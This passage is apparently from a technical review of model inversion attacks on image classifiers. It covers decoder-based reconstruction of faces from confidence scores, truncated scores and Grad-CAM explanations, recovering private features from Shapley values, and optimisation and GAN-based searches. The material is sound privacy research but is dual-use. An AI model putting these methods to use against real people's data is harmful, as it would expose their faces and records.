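The mutual-information bound fell most between CONV1 and CONV2, even though the samples still looked nearly alike. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information fine pixel detail contains. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If a layer left each value ambiguous between two adjacent levels, independently of the rest, it would lose 3,072 bits, and few viewers would notice. Losing the information about which of ten kinds of object the image shows would remove at most 3.3 bits. A large loss of information can therefore leave a private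 photograph recognisable.

To check their decoders, Nash and colleagues ran samples back through the classifier, as Teterwak and colleagues later did, and measured the distance between the resulting h and the original one. For a perfect decoder it would be zero. For comparison, they measured the distance to the nearest image in the training set. The averages for FC3, over 500 test images, were:

| Dataset | Nearest training image | One sample | Closest of ten samples |
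|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.122 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| SVHN | 0.292 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.739 | 0.579 |

In the convolutional layers, a single sample was always closer than the nearest training image. For CIFAR-10 at CONV1, it was about ten times closer (0.0040 against 0.0411). At FC3, a single sample was farther away on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 even the closest of ten samples was farther away. The training image has an advantage because it is the closest of about 50,000, but a decoder that had learned p(x | h) well would still produce a closer sample. Some of the variety in the CIFAR-10 samples therefore comes from the decoder's error rather than from detail that FC3 discarded.

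### How much does pooling discard?

Nash and colleagues then used their decoders to compare three classifier designs on affNIST, a set of MNIST digits randomly shifted, rotated and stretched on a 40 by 40 canvas. One classifier had the same design as before. Another applied global max pooling after CONV2, which keeps only the largest value in each channel and ignores where it occurred. The last one had fully connected layers in place of the convolutional ones. The bounds for FC3, without H(x), were:

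| Classifier | Test accuracy | Relative bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, no global pooling | 98.7% | −699.55 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 98.9% | −704.01 |
| Fully connected | 95.0% | −715.17 |

The two convolutional classifiers differ by 4.46 nats, or about 6.4 bits. With global pooling, the digit kept its style and rotation but changed position between samples, while without pooling its position stayed the same too. Losing the digit's position could plausibly account for the whole difference, since specifying one of 81 equally likely positions on a 9 by 9 grid takes 6.3 bits.

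A decoder trained on squared error would have hidden most of this. For the pooled classifier, it produced a heavy blur, as expected from averaging one digit over many positions. The blur shows that the layer lost information, but it doesn't reveal that style and rotation survived.

Nash and colleagues conclude that global pooling discards an estimated 4.5 nats. But they subtracted one lower bound from another, and the result need not equal the difference in information. Let k be each decoder's average divergence from the true distribution, the amount by which its bound falls short. Then:

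I(without pooling) − I(with pooling) = 4.46 + k(without pooling) − k(with pooling)

The estimate of 4.46 nats is right only if the two decoders fit equally well. If the pooled classifier's decoder had a loss 4.46 nats further above its minimum than the other decoder's, the two layers would contain the same amount of information. A difference that size is only 0.6% of the loss of about 700 nats, and Nash and colleagues report one figure for each classifier, without showing how much it varies across training runs. The pooled classifier's decoder may well fit worse, because it has the harder task of modeling every place where the digit might be. In that case, 4.46 nats is too high.

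The direction of the difference is more certain than its size. Moving a digit across an empty canvas hardly changes the largest value in each channel, so global pooling must make position harder to recover. No similar argument supports the result for the fully connected classifier. Its bound is 11.16 nats below the pooled classifier's, although its samples preserve position. The classifier may have lost other details, or its decoder may have fitted worse.

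### Information that a decoder can use

These bounds may not track mutual information. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network with strictly increasing activation functions almost always gives different inputs different outputs, however small the differences. If the inputs are discrete, the output then identifies the input exactly, so H(x | h) is zero and mutual information equals H(x) at every layer.

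The classifiers of Nash and colleagues use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and can therefore give different inputs the same output. Even so, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of such measurements, concludes that convolutional layers appear to be invertible on the images of a dataset. Where they are, the decoder's loss comes entirely from its own shortcomings.

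Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a better description of what such a decoder measures. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original text, but a reader without the key can use none of it. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(x | h) be the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees h, and H_V(x) the lowest without h. The usable information is:

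I_V(h → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | h)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed spherical Gaussian, it reduces to the input's total variance multiplied by R², the share of that variance the predictor explains. PixelCNN++ is a much richer family than these linear predictors, but it still doesn't include every possible predictor.

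Usable information is arguably the more relevant quantity for inversion, since attackers also have limited decoders. But any figure for it depends on the decoder used, and a stronger decoder can later raise that figure.

One way to test a comparison between two networks is to repeat it with decoders of different sizes. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for single layers of convolutional classifiers, reconstructing small patches of each layer's input and measuring R². When a layer compressed its input, wider decoders kept recovering more of it, so the paper treats its R² values as lower bounds. In 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained layer and a random one, the layer that preserved more of its input was the same with the smallest decoder as with the largest. The affNIST comparison was not repeated with decoders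 of different sizes.

### Does training make a network discard its input?

Nash and colleagues also applied their bound to the dispute over whether training makes a network discard information about its inputs. If it does, a well-trained target model should be harder to invert than a poorly trained one.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, had reported such an effect. They trained small networks with up to seven hidden layers on 12 binary inputs, giving only 4,096 possible patterns. The activation function was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. To compute mutual information, they sorted each neuron's values into 30 equal bins. Information about the input rose during a short fitting phase and then fell during a much longer compression phase. They believe this compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit,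 meaning that they work as well on new data as on training data.

Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with tanh, but the compression disappeared with ReLU. They explain the difference with a single neuron. As training increases a tanh neuron's weight, its outputs first spread over more bins and then pile up in the two end bins, so the measured information falls to about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its outputs keep spreading. The bins are used only to measure information, and the network itself passes on the exact values.

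Saxe and colleagues also found networks that worked well on new data without compressing, and networks that compressed without working well. But when some of a network's inputs were irrelevant to its task, it did lose information about them, while it was fitting the labels and not in a later phase.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned measurements had been tracking clustering. During training, a network moves its representations of inputs from the same class closer together, so more of them fall into the same bin.

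Nash and colleagues trained decoders on their MNIST classifier at five stages, from before training to after 100,000 weight updates. The bound rose and then fell at every layer, even though the classifier uses ReLU. They also trained a classifier to overfit, using only 100 images and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training). The bound for this classifier was considerably higher. They take both results as support for Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, and suggest that Saxe and colleagues' estimation methods explain the disagreement.

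Clustering is another possible explanation. As images of one class move closer together in the classifier's layers, the differences between them shrink and may become harder for PixelCNN++ to use. The bound would then fall without any loss of mutual information. The practical result for inversion is similar, though a better decoder might recover those differences. The comparison with the overfitted classifier is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two classifiers differed in both training data and dropout.

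Later work has not restored the original claim. Geiger's review found the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new data more convincing than the evidence for one. Schwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites several studies that observed compression in networks with ReLU or convolutional layers, one of them on ImageNet. Compression is therefore not confined to tanh networks, but whether researchers observe it depends heavily on how they estimate information.

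Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided much of the estimation problem by studying layers whose neurons output only 0 or 1. Ten such neurons can produce at most 1,024 patterns, few enough to count reliably with 10,000 test images. They trained 375 networks, and in a large majority of the experiments, information about the input ended at least 25% below its peak.

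The link between retained information and accuracy was inconsistent. In one group of networks on MNIST, those that retained less were more accurate (a rank correlation of −0.76). In a group on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, those that retained less were less accurate (+0.86). A network can discard information it needs as well as irrelevant detail. These were small networks, and the reliable measurements cover only their narrowest layers. Still, the results give no reason to assume that an accurate model's outputs reveal little about its inputs.

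### Diffusion decoders

PixelCNN++ works best on small images, and most papers that use it stop at 32 by 32 pixels. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, sampled 256 by 256 images by using a diffusion model as the decoder. Training mixes a photograph x with random noise ε, in proportions that depend on a step number t:

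x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases, so x_t is almost pure noise at the last steps. The decoder is trained to predict the noise ε from x_t, t and the representation h by minimising ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, h) − ε‖². To sample an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The same h gives different images for different starting noise.

This loss is also a squared error, but the samples are sharp because the decoder averages only over images that fit both h and the current noisy image. At first many images fit, so its prediction is blurry. Once random variation moves a pixel towards white, black becomes less likely, and the next prediction is closer to white. The decoder conditions on the partly denoised image much as PixelCNN++ conditions on earlier pixels.

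Bordes and colleagues studied *self-supervised* encoders, which learn from images without labels. Many of these encoders learn to give similar representations to altered copies of a photograph, such as crops or recoloured versions. Yet images sampled from the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 returns for a whole image kept the scale of the object, the colours of the background and whether the photograph was in colour. Researchers had often assumed that this kind of training removes such information from the representation.

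During training, a small extra network called a projector processes the representation further. Users normally discard the projector afterwards and store the representation. Samples from the projector's output kept only the general content, so the stored representation is more revealing. Samples from a ResNet trained with labels kept less of the background and style than those from self-supervised networks. These findings come from looking at example images, not from measuring error.

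Bordes and colleagues encoded their samples again and ranked 50,000 validation images by how close each image's representation was to the sample's. The image whose representation was used to generate the sample ranked first almost every time, with a mean rank of 1.00 for the encoder DINO and 1.01 for SwAV. This result is much better than PixelCNN++'s on CIFAR-10 at FC3, but the tests differ. A sample's representation can be closer to the original image's than to those of the other 49,999 and still not match h exactly.

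These samples resemble the original photograph without copying it, which fits with Gui and colleagues' poor reconstructions from a frozen encoder's single vector.

The noise-prediction error used to train Bordes and colleagues' decoder is not the log-probability of the image, so it cannot simply replace the loss in the mutual-information bound. The decoder shows what varies, but it gives no figure for the mutual information in nats.

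Other researchers have adopted the method to inspect their own encoders. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) describes a network that predicts the representation of a hidden part of an image. The paper uses Bordes and colleagues' decoder to turn those predictions into pictures. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) trains diffusion decoders on DINO's 768-number representations of celebrity faces and churches. These decoders save computation by removing noise from a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels.

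*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses such decoders to show what a change in a representation would look like. It trains three kinds, including one that works on a grid of patch tokens, and keeps the encoder frozen so the images reflect the encoder's own representation.

Images can sometimes be sampled from a representation without a decoder trained on pairs of representations and images. *Unconditional CNN denoisers contain sparse semantic representation of images* (2025) uses a network trained only to remove noise, and represents an image by averages of the network's internal activations. To find other images with the same representation, the method alternates between removing noise and adjusting the image until its representation matches. The adjustments use gradients from inside the network, so the method needs white-box access, which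 a trained decoder does not.

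## Can an attacker train a decoder without the private data?

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders on ImageNet, the dataset AlexNet was trained on, and used all 1,000 of AlexNet's scores. People who study their own network can do that, but someone attacking a commercial service usually has neither the training photographs nor the complete scores. Yang and colleagues designed their decoder to work without either. They trained it on photographs of people who were not in the face classifier's training data, and judged its reconstructions highly recognisable even when it received only 10 of the classifier's 530 scores.

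The work later appeared at CCS, a computer security conference, with Jiyi Zhang as an additional author and a new title, *Neural Network Inversion in Adversarial Setting via Background Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019).

### What the attacker has

The attacker has black-box access to the classifier and doesn't know who is in its training photographs, but knows that it classifies faces and what size of picture it accepts. If the number of classes isn't public, the attacker can send many faces and count the different names that come back. Yang and colleagues did this with photographs of other people and found all 530 classes.

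The attacker also needs the model's scores for the victim's photograph. The victim may have posted these scores online, but the attacker may have only the m highest. Yang and colleagues replace the missing scores with zeros and call this operation trunc_m. With five classes, for example, trunc₂ changes (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) to (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

The ideal reconstruction is then the most probable face whose truncated scores match this list. More faces match the truncated list than the full one, because the classifier may divide the remaining 0.2 among the other three classes in any way.

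### Learning from strangers

The auxiliary data came from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Yang and colleagues removed the 296 people who also appear in FaceScrub, which left 195,727 photographs of 9,881 people. None of these people belongs to the classifier's 530 classes, but the classifier still divides its probability among those classes. A stranger's scores therefore roughly describe their resemblance to the people in those classes, such as "quite like person 12 and a little like person 301". A decoder can learn how these scores relate to faces and then use them to reconstruct a face that was not in its training data.

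The decoder expands the 530 scores into a 4 by 4 grid and doubles the grid's height and width four times to reach 64 by 64 pixels. It has about 20 million weights, half as many as Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder for AlexNet's logits, and it trains on squared error alone.

To find out how much the choice of auxiliary data matters, Yang and colleagues trained separate decoders on three kinds of data. They did this for the face classifier and for classifiers of MNIST digits:

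| Auxiliary data | Face classifier | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | FaceScrub | MNIST |
| "Generic" | CelebA, without the overlapping people | The five digits that the classifier had not learned |
| Mismatched | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |

They describe the generic data as coming from a broader distribution. That fits CelebA but not the five remaining digits, which are a different set rather than a broader one.

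The reconstructions improved as the auxiliary data became more similar to the classifier's training data. The decoder trained on CelebA reproduced the faces of people in FaceScrub, none of whom had appeared in its training data. The digit decoder reconstructed 5, 6, 7 and 9 fairly accurately after training only on other digits, so it must have learned how scores relate to strokes and not just one picture for each class.

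The decoders trained on CIFAR-10 did poorly. Yang and colleagues suggest that a face classifier extracts too little information from pictures of frogs and lorries for its scores to describe them. The decoder's prior must also contribute to the poor results, since a decoder can't learn what a face looks like from those pictures.

The same-source result is hard to interpret. According to the paper's text, this decoder trained on the classifier's own training photographs, but the paper's table of datasets lists the half kept for testing. Either way, the decoder had probably trained on some of the photographs it reconstructed.

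Besides closeness, the classifier's confidence on the decoder's training images matters. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) study a defence in the same setting in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*. They report that a decoder had a lower reconstruction loss when trained on images the classifier labelled with high confidence than when trained on images it labelled with low confidence.

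To choose auxiliary data, an attacker also needs to know what the classifier is for, and may not, as Gu and Chen point out in *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack*. In *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) propose a way to find out from labels alone. They send the classifier photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, along with shifted, rotated and distorted copies, and measure what share of each category it assigns to a given class. For the aeroplane class of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the best matches were airliners (0.94), wings (0.92) and warplanes (0.84), but hammerhead sharks (0.74) came next. A second score, which is higher for categories that lie close together in ImageNet's tree of categories, helps to exclude mismatches such as the sharks.

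Zhang and colleagues tested the selected pictures by using them to clone a CIFAR-10 classifier, which means training a copy to give the same labels. The copy trained on these pictures reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for one trained on Caltech 101, another collection of object photographs. Cloning only requires matching labels, so this result doesn't show that a decoder would improve as much.

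### Training on truncated scores

When Dosovitskiy and Brox kept only AlexNet's five largest logits, their decoder lost most of the picture, but it had trained only on complete lists. Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy. They truncated the scores of the auxiliary photographs to the same m before training, so that the decoder G learned to minimise

E[‖G(trunc_m(f(a))) − a‖²]

where a is an auxiliary photograph and f is the classifier. They compared this decoder with one trained on complete scores, and gave each of them the top 10, 50 or 100 scores for a face, or all 530.

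The decoder trained on complete scores produced meaningless pictures when m was small and recognisable ones only when m was very large. The decoder trained on truncated scores produced a recognisable face at every m, although it was a more generic picture of the person when m was small. For one photograph of a person whose head was turned to the side, the reconstruction faced forwards with 10 or 50 scores and to the side with 100.

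For that photograph, the evidence about pose was apparently in the scores ranked 51st to 100th, which were for people the classifier rated very unlikely. This fits Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that much of the information about an image is in the small scores. Without them, the reconstructed face turned forwards because of the squared-error loss. When the scores don't determine the pose, this loss makes the decoder average over the auxiliary faces that fit, and most of those are frontal.

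Training on truncated lists teaches the decoder that a zero may stand for a missing score, but it cannot restore the information those scores contained. Even so, withholding scores protects users less than Dosovitskiy and Brox's pictures suggested.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of people the classifier could name, from 10 to 530, and released all the scores each time. Reconstructions were more accurate with more classes. However, a classifier of ten people also trains on far fewer photographs and may extract less information from any face, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of releasing more scores.

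The decoder does not work on the probabilities directly, because most of them are close to zero and differ very little. Yang and colleagues convert each probability p_i into an approximate logit:

z_i = log p_i + c

Training adjusts the constant c along with the decoder's weights. A single constant cannot restore the true logits, because softmax removes a different amount for each photograph.

The constant may matter more for truncated lists. The missing scores are replaced with zeros, which have no logarithm, and the paper does not explain how it handles them. One workable method is to convert the visible scores first and fill in the zeros afterwards. Without a constant, scores of 0.6 and 0.2 would become −0.51 and −1.61, so a missing score, set to 0, would be higher than both. With c = 5, they become 4.49 and 3.39, both above 0.

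### A face from a name

Setting m = 1 turns the same method into class reconstruction. During training, the decoder receives only the top class and its score, with zeros everywhere else. The attacker then gives it a one-hot vector, with 1 for the chosen person and 0 for everyone else, and repeats this to get one face for each of the 530 people. Yang and colleagues found these faces highly recognisable, with features such as beards. Neither a decoder trained on complete scores nor an older optimisation-based attack produced recognisable faces.

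All the reconstructed faces looked straight ahead, although the classifier had trained on photographs from many angles. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder captured each person's general appearance, but averaging could also explain it. The decoder's training data included no photographs of the 530 people. For each of them, it contained a mean of about 369 photographs of strangers whom the classifier had matched to that person. Training with squared error makes the decoder return something close to the average of those photographs.

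The reconstruction is a composite of lookalikes, so it cannot show a distinguishing mark that none of them has. It can resemble the real person if the features the classifier relies on are also the ones people notice.

### When the developer is the attacker

Yang and colleagues also consider a developer who trains a classifier, sells it and later obtains scores that its users have shared. The developer can train the classifier together with the decoder by adding the reconstruction error to the classifier's loss, and a customer who checked only the classifier's accuracy would notice little change. The classifier learns to put more information about the picture into its scores, which the decoder learns to use. Dosovitskiy and Brox had seen a similar effect in their autoencoders, where training could also change AlexNet's weights.

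The next table gives results on FaceScrub photographs that neither network had trained on. The accuracy is lower than the earlier 85.7% because these classifiers trained on half of FaceScrub instead of 80%.

| Training | Classifier accuracy | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, decoder uses the classifier's training data | 78.3% | 0.1072 |
| Joint, on the same data | 76.8% | 0.0085 |
| Separate, decoder uses the same data plus CelebA | 78.3% | 0.0083 |

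Joint training reduced the loss by 92% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. On MNIST, it reduced the loss from 0.3120 to 0.0197, while accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.2%.

In the last row, adding CelebA to the decoder's data lowered the loss slightly more than joint training did, without changing the classifier. Much of joint training's apparent benefit therefore comes from a weak baseline. The MNIST baseline is even weaker. If the loss is the average squared error per pixel, as its size suggests, a plain mid-grey picture would have a loss of at most 0.25, which is better than the baseline's 0.3120.

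A likely cause is that classifiers give more confident scores to the photographs they trained on than to new ones. A decoder trained only on those confident scores is poorly prepared for the scores of new photographs. CelebA faces are new to the classifier, so their scores are closer to those the decoder will later receive.

The decoder in the last row still trained on the private FaceScrub photographs, though, about 24,000 of them alongside the 196,000 from CelebA, so that row doesn't describe an outsider's attack. The paper gives no loss for a decoder trained on CelebA alone, so its figures cannot show how much worse an attacker does without the private data.

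### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence that a decoder trained on strangers' faces can reconstruct private ones therefore consists of example images. Yang and colleagues chose the examples at random, which guards against showing only the best ones. But they did not test whether people or a face-recognition system could match the reconstructions to the originals. The images are also small and greyscale.

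The auxiliary data was about as similar to the private data as a separate dataset can be. Both CelebA and FaceScrub contain photographs of well-known people, and 296 of FaceScrub's 530 people also appeared in CelebA before Yang and colleagues removed them from it. An attacker may not find such similar data for a classifier of, say, rare medical scans. The results show that a decoder can be trained without photographs of the same people, but they don't show that any large collection of faces would work.

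The attack also takes one query for each auxiliary photograph, or nearly 200,000 in this case, and the paper does not test smaller sets. A much smaller set can be enough when the attacker has the model and sees its hidden activations, which carry more information than class scores. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) examines systems in which a user's device runs the first part of a network and sends the resulting activations to a server. A decoder trained on as few as 100 images did better than a white-box optimisation attack, and it also worked on classes missing from its training data.

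### Explanations released with a prediction

Some services return an explanation along with the scores. For images, this is often a saliency map, a grid that marks the parts of the picture that influenced the prediction. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained decoders with and without such maps. Their attacker obtains a user's prediction and map from breached storage, an intercepted transmission or a social media post. Beyond that, the attacker has only black-box access to the model and a separate set of images.

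Their main example is a classifier that assigns a face to one of six emotions. Six scores contain little about who the person is, and reconstructions from the scores alone looked much the same for different people. The explanation came from Grad-CAM, a method that computes

E = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

A_k is the grid of activations in channel k of the classifier's last convolutional layer. The weight α_k is the average gradient of the chosen emotion's score with respect to that grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The resulting 16 by 16 map adds 256 values to the six scores, and each value in the map corresponds to a known place in the photograph.

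The decoder recovered more when its design preserved positions in the map. Flattening the map into a list and appending it to the scores helped least. The decoder did better with a U-Net, which shrinks the map in steps and passes the grid from each step directly to the decoder layer of the same size. Combining both methods gave the best results.

To measure the privacy loss, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise people in the original photographs and tested it on the reconstructions. Adding an explanation raised its accuracy by a factor of up to 33, and releasing each channel's grid separately raised it by a factor of up to 42. These factors are large partly because accuracy started low. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a 42-fold increase means that it was at most 2.4% without explanations, and guessing among the dataset's roughly 100 people would be right about 1% of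 the time. For a classifier that already identified people, an explanation raised accuracy by a factor of at most 2.4.

Releasing the grids separately amounts to releasing a hidden layer. The 512 grids, each 16 by 16, contain 131,072 numbers for a photograph of 16,384 pixels.

The risk depends on what an explanation contains as well as its size. The decoders recovered less from a plain gradient map, which has one value for each of the 16,384 pixels, than from the 256 values of Grad-CAM. A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel, whereas Grad-CAM uses activations, which are a processed version of the photograph. The most revealing single map was the gradient multiplied by the photograph's own pixel values.

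Zhao and colleagues also improved reconstructions from classifiers that give no explanations. The attacker trains a substitute classifier that produces explanation maps, then trains a network to predict those maps from the target model's scores. A decoder reconstructs the input from the scores and the predicted map, so during the attack the attacker needs only the target model's scores. This raised recognition accuracy by a factor of up to 2.15.

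The predicted map comes entirely from the scores, so it adds no information about the photograph. The extra training must have helped the decoder use information already in the scores, which is usable information in Xu and colleagues' sense. A plain decoder, such as the one in Yang and colleagues' attack, can therefore underestimate what the scores reveal.

It also makes the results for real explanations harder to interpret, because part of their benefit may come from the larger decoder rather than the map. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies, recommends comparing each attacker with one that lacks the explanation but is otherwise identical.

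Zhao and colleagues gave their attacker auxiliary data closer to the private data than Yang and colleagues did. They split each dataset evenly between the classifier and the attacker. In the identity experiments, both halves must have contained the same people, because Zhao and colleagues tested the classifier on the attacker's half. The decoder had therefore trained on other photographs of the people it reconstructed. When they trained it on a different face dataset, explanations still helped, but less.

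The target model's accuracy did not affect how well the decoder worked, although higher confidence in a prediction helped slightly. Earlier work on class reconstruction had found that more accurate models were easier to attack. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to their goal, which is to reconstruct one user's photograph rather than the typical face of a class.

Explanations of predictions on tabular data carry a similar risk. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack by Luo and colleagues on Shapley values, which measure how much each input feature contributes to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The attacker submits their own records to learn how feature values relate to Shapley values, then uses that relationship to reconstruct another customer's record from that customer's explanation. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack on services from Google,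 Microsoft and IBM.

For a linear model, the reconstruction can be exact. If feature i has the value x_i, the average x̄_i and the weight w_i, its Shapley value is φ_i = w_i(x_i − x̄_i). Someone who knows the weight and the average can solve for the private value, as long as the weight is not zero:

x_i = x̄_i + φ_i / w_i

### Newer black-box attacks

*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) keeps the decoder method but replaces the collected auxiliary data with the output of a generative model. The attacker no longer has to find a suitable dataset but still needs to know what kind of picture to generate.

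When the target model returns only labels, the attack picks a generated picture of the named class. The paper warns that this picture could still reveal sensitive characteristics of people in the training data, but that seems doubtful, because a generated picture of a dog depends on what the generator learned about dogs, not on the target model's private photographs.

Other recent black-box attacks on image classifiers search for each face instead of decoding it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*From Head to Tail*, 2025) train a substitute model to find good starting points, then improve them with a search that needs no gradients. They report using about 5% as many queries as earlier black-box attacks. *PPO-MI* (Shou, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to search an image generator's inputs for ones whose images get the desired prediction from the classifier.

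An attacker can guide a search even when the service returns only labels. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Kahla and colleagues in which the attacker changes a picture slightly and checks whether the label changes. All these searches aim to reconstruct training data, and they require new queries to the target model for each person reconstructed, whereas a decoder needs queries only to build its training set.

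## How does a decoder differ from optimising an input directly?

Optimisation-based inversion trains no second network and instead runs a new search for each output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied it to a near copy of AlexNet shortly before Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders, so both methods have been tested on almost the same network.

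### The search, step by step

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search works as follows:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the image through the target model.
3. Measure the squared distance between the resulting output and the wanted one.
4. Add a penalty for properties that natural images rarely have.
5. Use the gradient to find how each pixel affects the total, and change every pixel slightly so that the total falls.
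6. Repeat for a few hundred steps, then continue with smaller steps until the total stops falling.

If f is the target model, y the output to invert and R the penalty, the search looks for

x̂ = argmin ‖f(x) − y‖² / ‖y‖² + R(x)

Yang and colleagues defined the ideal as the most probable input whose output is exactly y. The search relaxes this by accepting an output close to y and using R(x) as a proxy for how improbable x is.

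The penalty has two parts. The first adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from the average. Doubling a pixel's distance from the average multiplies its penalty by 64, which keeps pixels within a normal range. The second, called total variation, adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A jump from 0 to 1 between two pixels adds 1 to the penalty, but ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. This favours gradual changes, which removes isolated spikes but also blurs edges. Neither part contains any information about what photographs show, so the penalty discourages static but not errors such as a third eye on a face.

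Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from AlexNet's logits had an average output error of 8.5%, where 100% is the average distance between the outputs of two test images. A penalty one hundredth as strong reduced the error to 5.3%. But with a much weaker penalty, the images barely resembled natural ones, even though their outputs matched well.

Optimising an input from different random starts produces different images. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the deepest layers showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. Like samples from Nash and colleagues' density decoder, such images show some of what the output does not determine about the input. However, optimisation does not assign probabilities to images, so an image it finds often is not necessarily a likely one.

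### From drug doses to faces

Both ways of inverting a network are older than deep learning. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit Williams (1986) with the idea of looking for an input whose output best matches a given one. They list Linden and Kindermann (1989) among the early algorithms similar to theirs. Those early algorithms used no prior over natural images. Mahendran and Vedaldi also cite a 1995 textbook by Bishop for the idea of training a second network as the inverse, and note that the lack of a unique inverse complicates this.

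Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, turned inversion into a privacy attack and called it model inversion. They studied models that recommend doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's genes and background. An attacker with the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. The attack chooses the value v of the unknown marker that is most probable given the dose y and the known details k:

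v̂ = argmax P(v | k) · P(y | k, v)

Suppose that, for a patient with certain known details, the model would recommend 35, 28 or 21 milligrams a week, depending on whether the patient has zero, one or two copies of a gene variant. If the patient takes 29 milligrams, one copy is the best guess, unless having one copy is very rare among such patients. With only three candidates, the attacker can try them all and needs no gradient.

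An attacker cannot try every possible image, so Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used gradient descent to attack face classifiers in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). Future of Privacy Forum's *Warning Signs* (2019) reprints their best-known result, a recovered face next to a training photograph of the same person. The attacker had only the person's name and access to a system that returned a confidence score.

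Optimising an input directly reconstructed a class rather than a particular training photograph, because a name and a score do not identify one photograph. It therefore does not fit the Forum's description of model inversion as recreating the actual training data. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, by Chen, Kahla and colleagues, reports that the method did much better than guessing on some shallow networks with greyscale images, though its pictures were blurry, and that it failed completely on deep networks and colour images. On a deep network, the search easily stops at a meaningless pattern of pixels.

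### Searching a generator instead of pixels

*The Secret Revealer* (2020) addressed this problem by changing what the search adjusts. The attacker first trains a GAN on public photographs, which need not show anyone in the private data. Its generator G turns a *latent vector* z, a fairly short list of random numbers, into a face. The attacker then keeps G fixed and adjusts z. In outline, the search for person c is

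ẑ = argmin −log f_c(G(z)) − λ · log D(G(z))

where f_c is the target model's probability for that person and D is the discriminator's estimate that the picture is real. The generator acts as the prior, because every candidate is something it can draw.

Chen and colleagues reported that the best existing attack was 45% accurate, measured by how often a separate classifier recognised the right person in its pictures. They asked whether the accuracy was low because deep networks retain little about private faces or because the attack was weak. To test this, they trained the discriminator to predict the target model's scores for public photographs as well as to detect generated images. They also searched for a mean and a spread of latent vectors for each person, instead of a single vector. These changes raised the success rate by up to 150%, which means the attack's weakness had accounted for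 much of the apparent privacy.

Struppek and colleagues wanted an attack that could use any ready-made generator. For each person, they draw 2,000 random latent vectors and keep the 200 whose faces score highest. At every step of the search, they randomly crop each generated face before running it through the target model, so that a high score cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. Afterwards, they apply 100 random crops to each face and keep the 50 faces whose scores remain highest across the crops.

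They also replaced the usual loss, −log f_c, whose gradient with respect to the person's logit is f_c − 1. At a score of 0.99 that gradient is only −0.01, so the search nearly stops, even if the face still looks like someone else. The new loss, based on hyperbolic distance, keeps a usable gradient at high scores. In tests on a classifier of FaceScrub faces, a separate classifier recognised 93.95% of the results with the new loss and 76.02% with the usual one.

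The results still depend on the prior. Recognition fell from 93.95% to 75.04% on FaceScrub and from 82.96% to 37.14% on CelebA when the generator was trained on faces from works of art instead of ordinary photographs.

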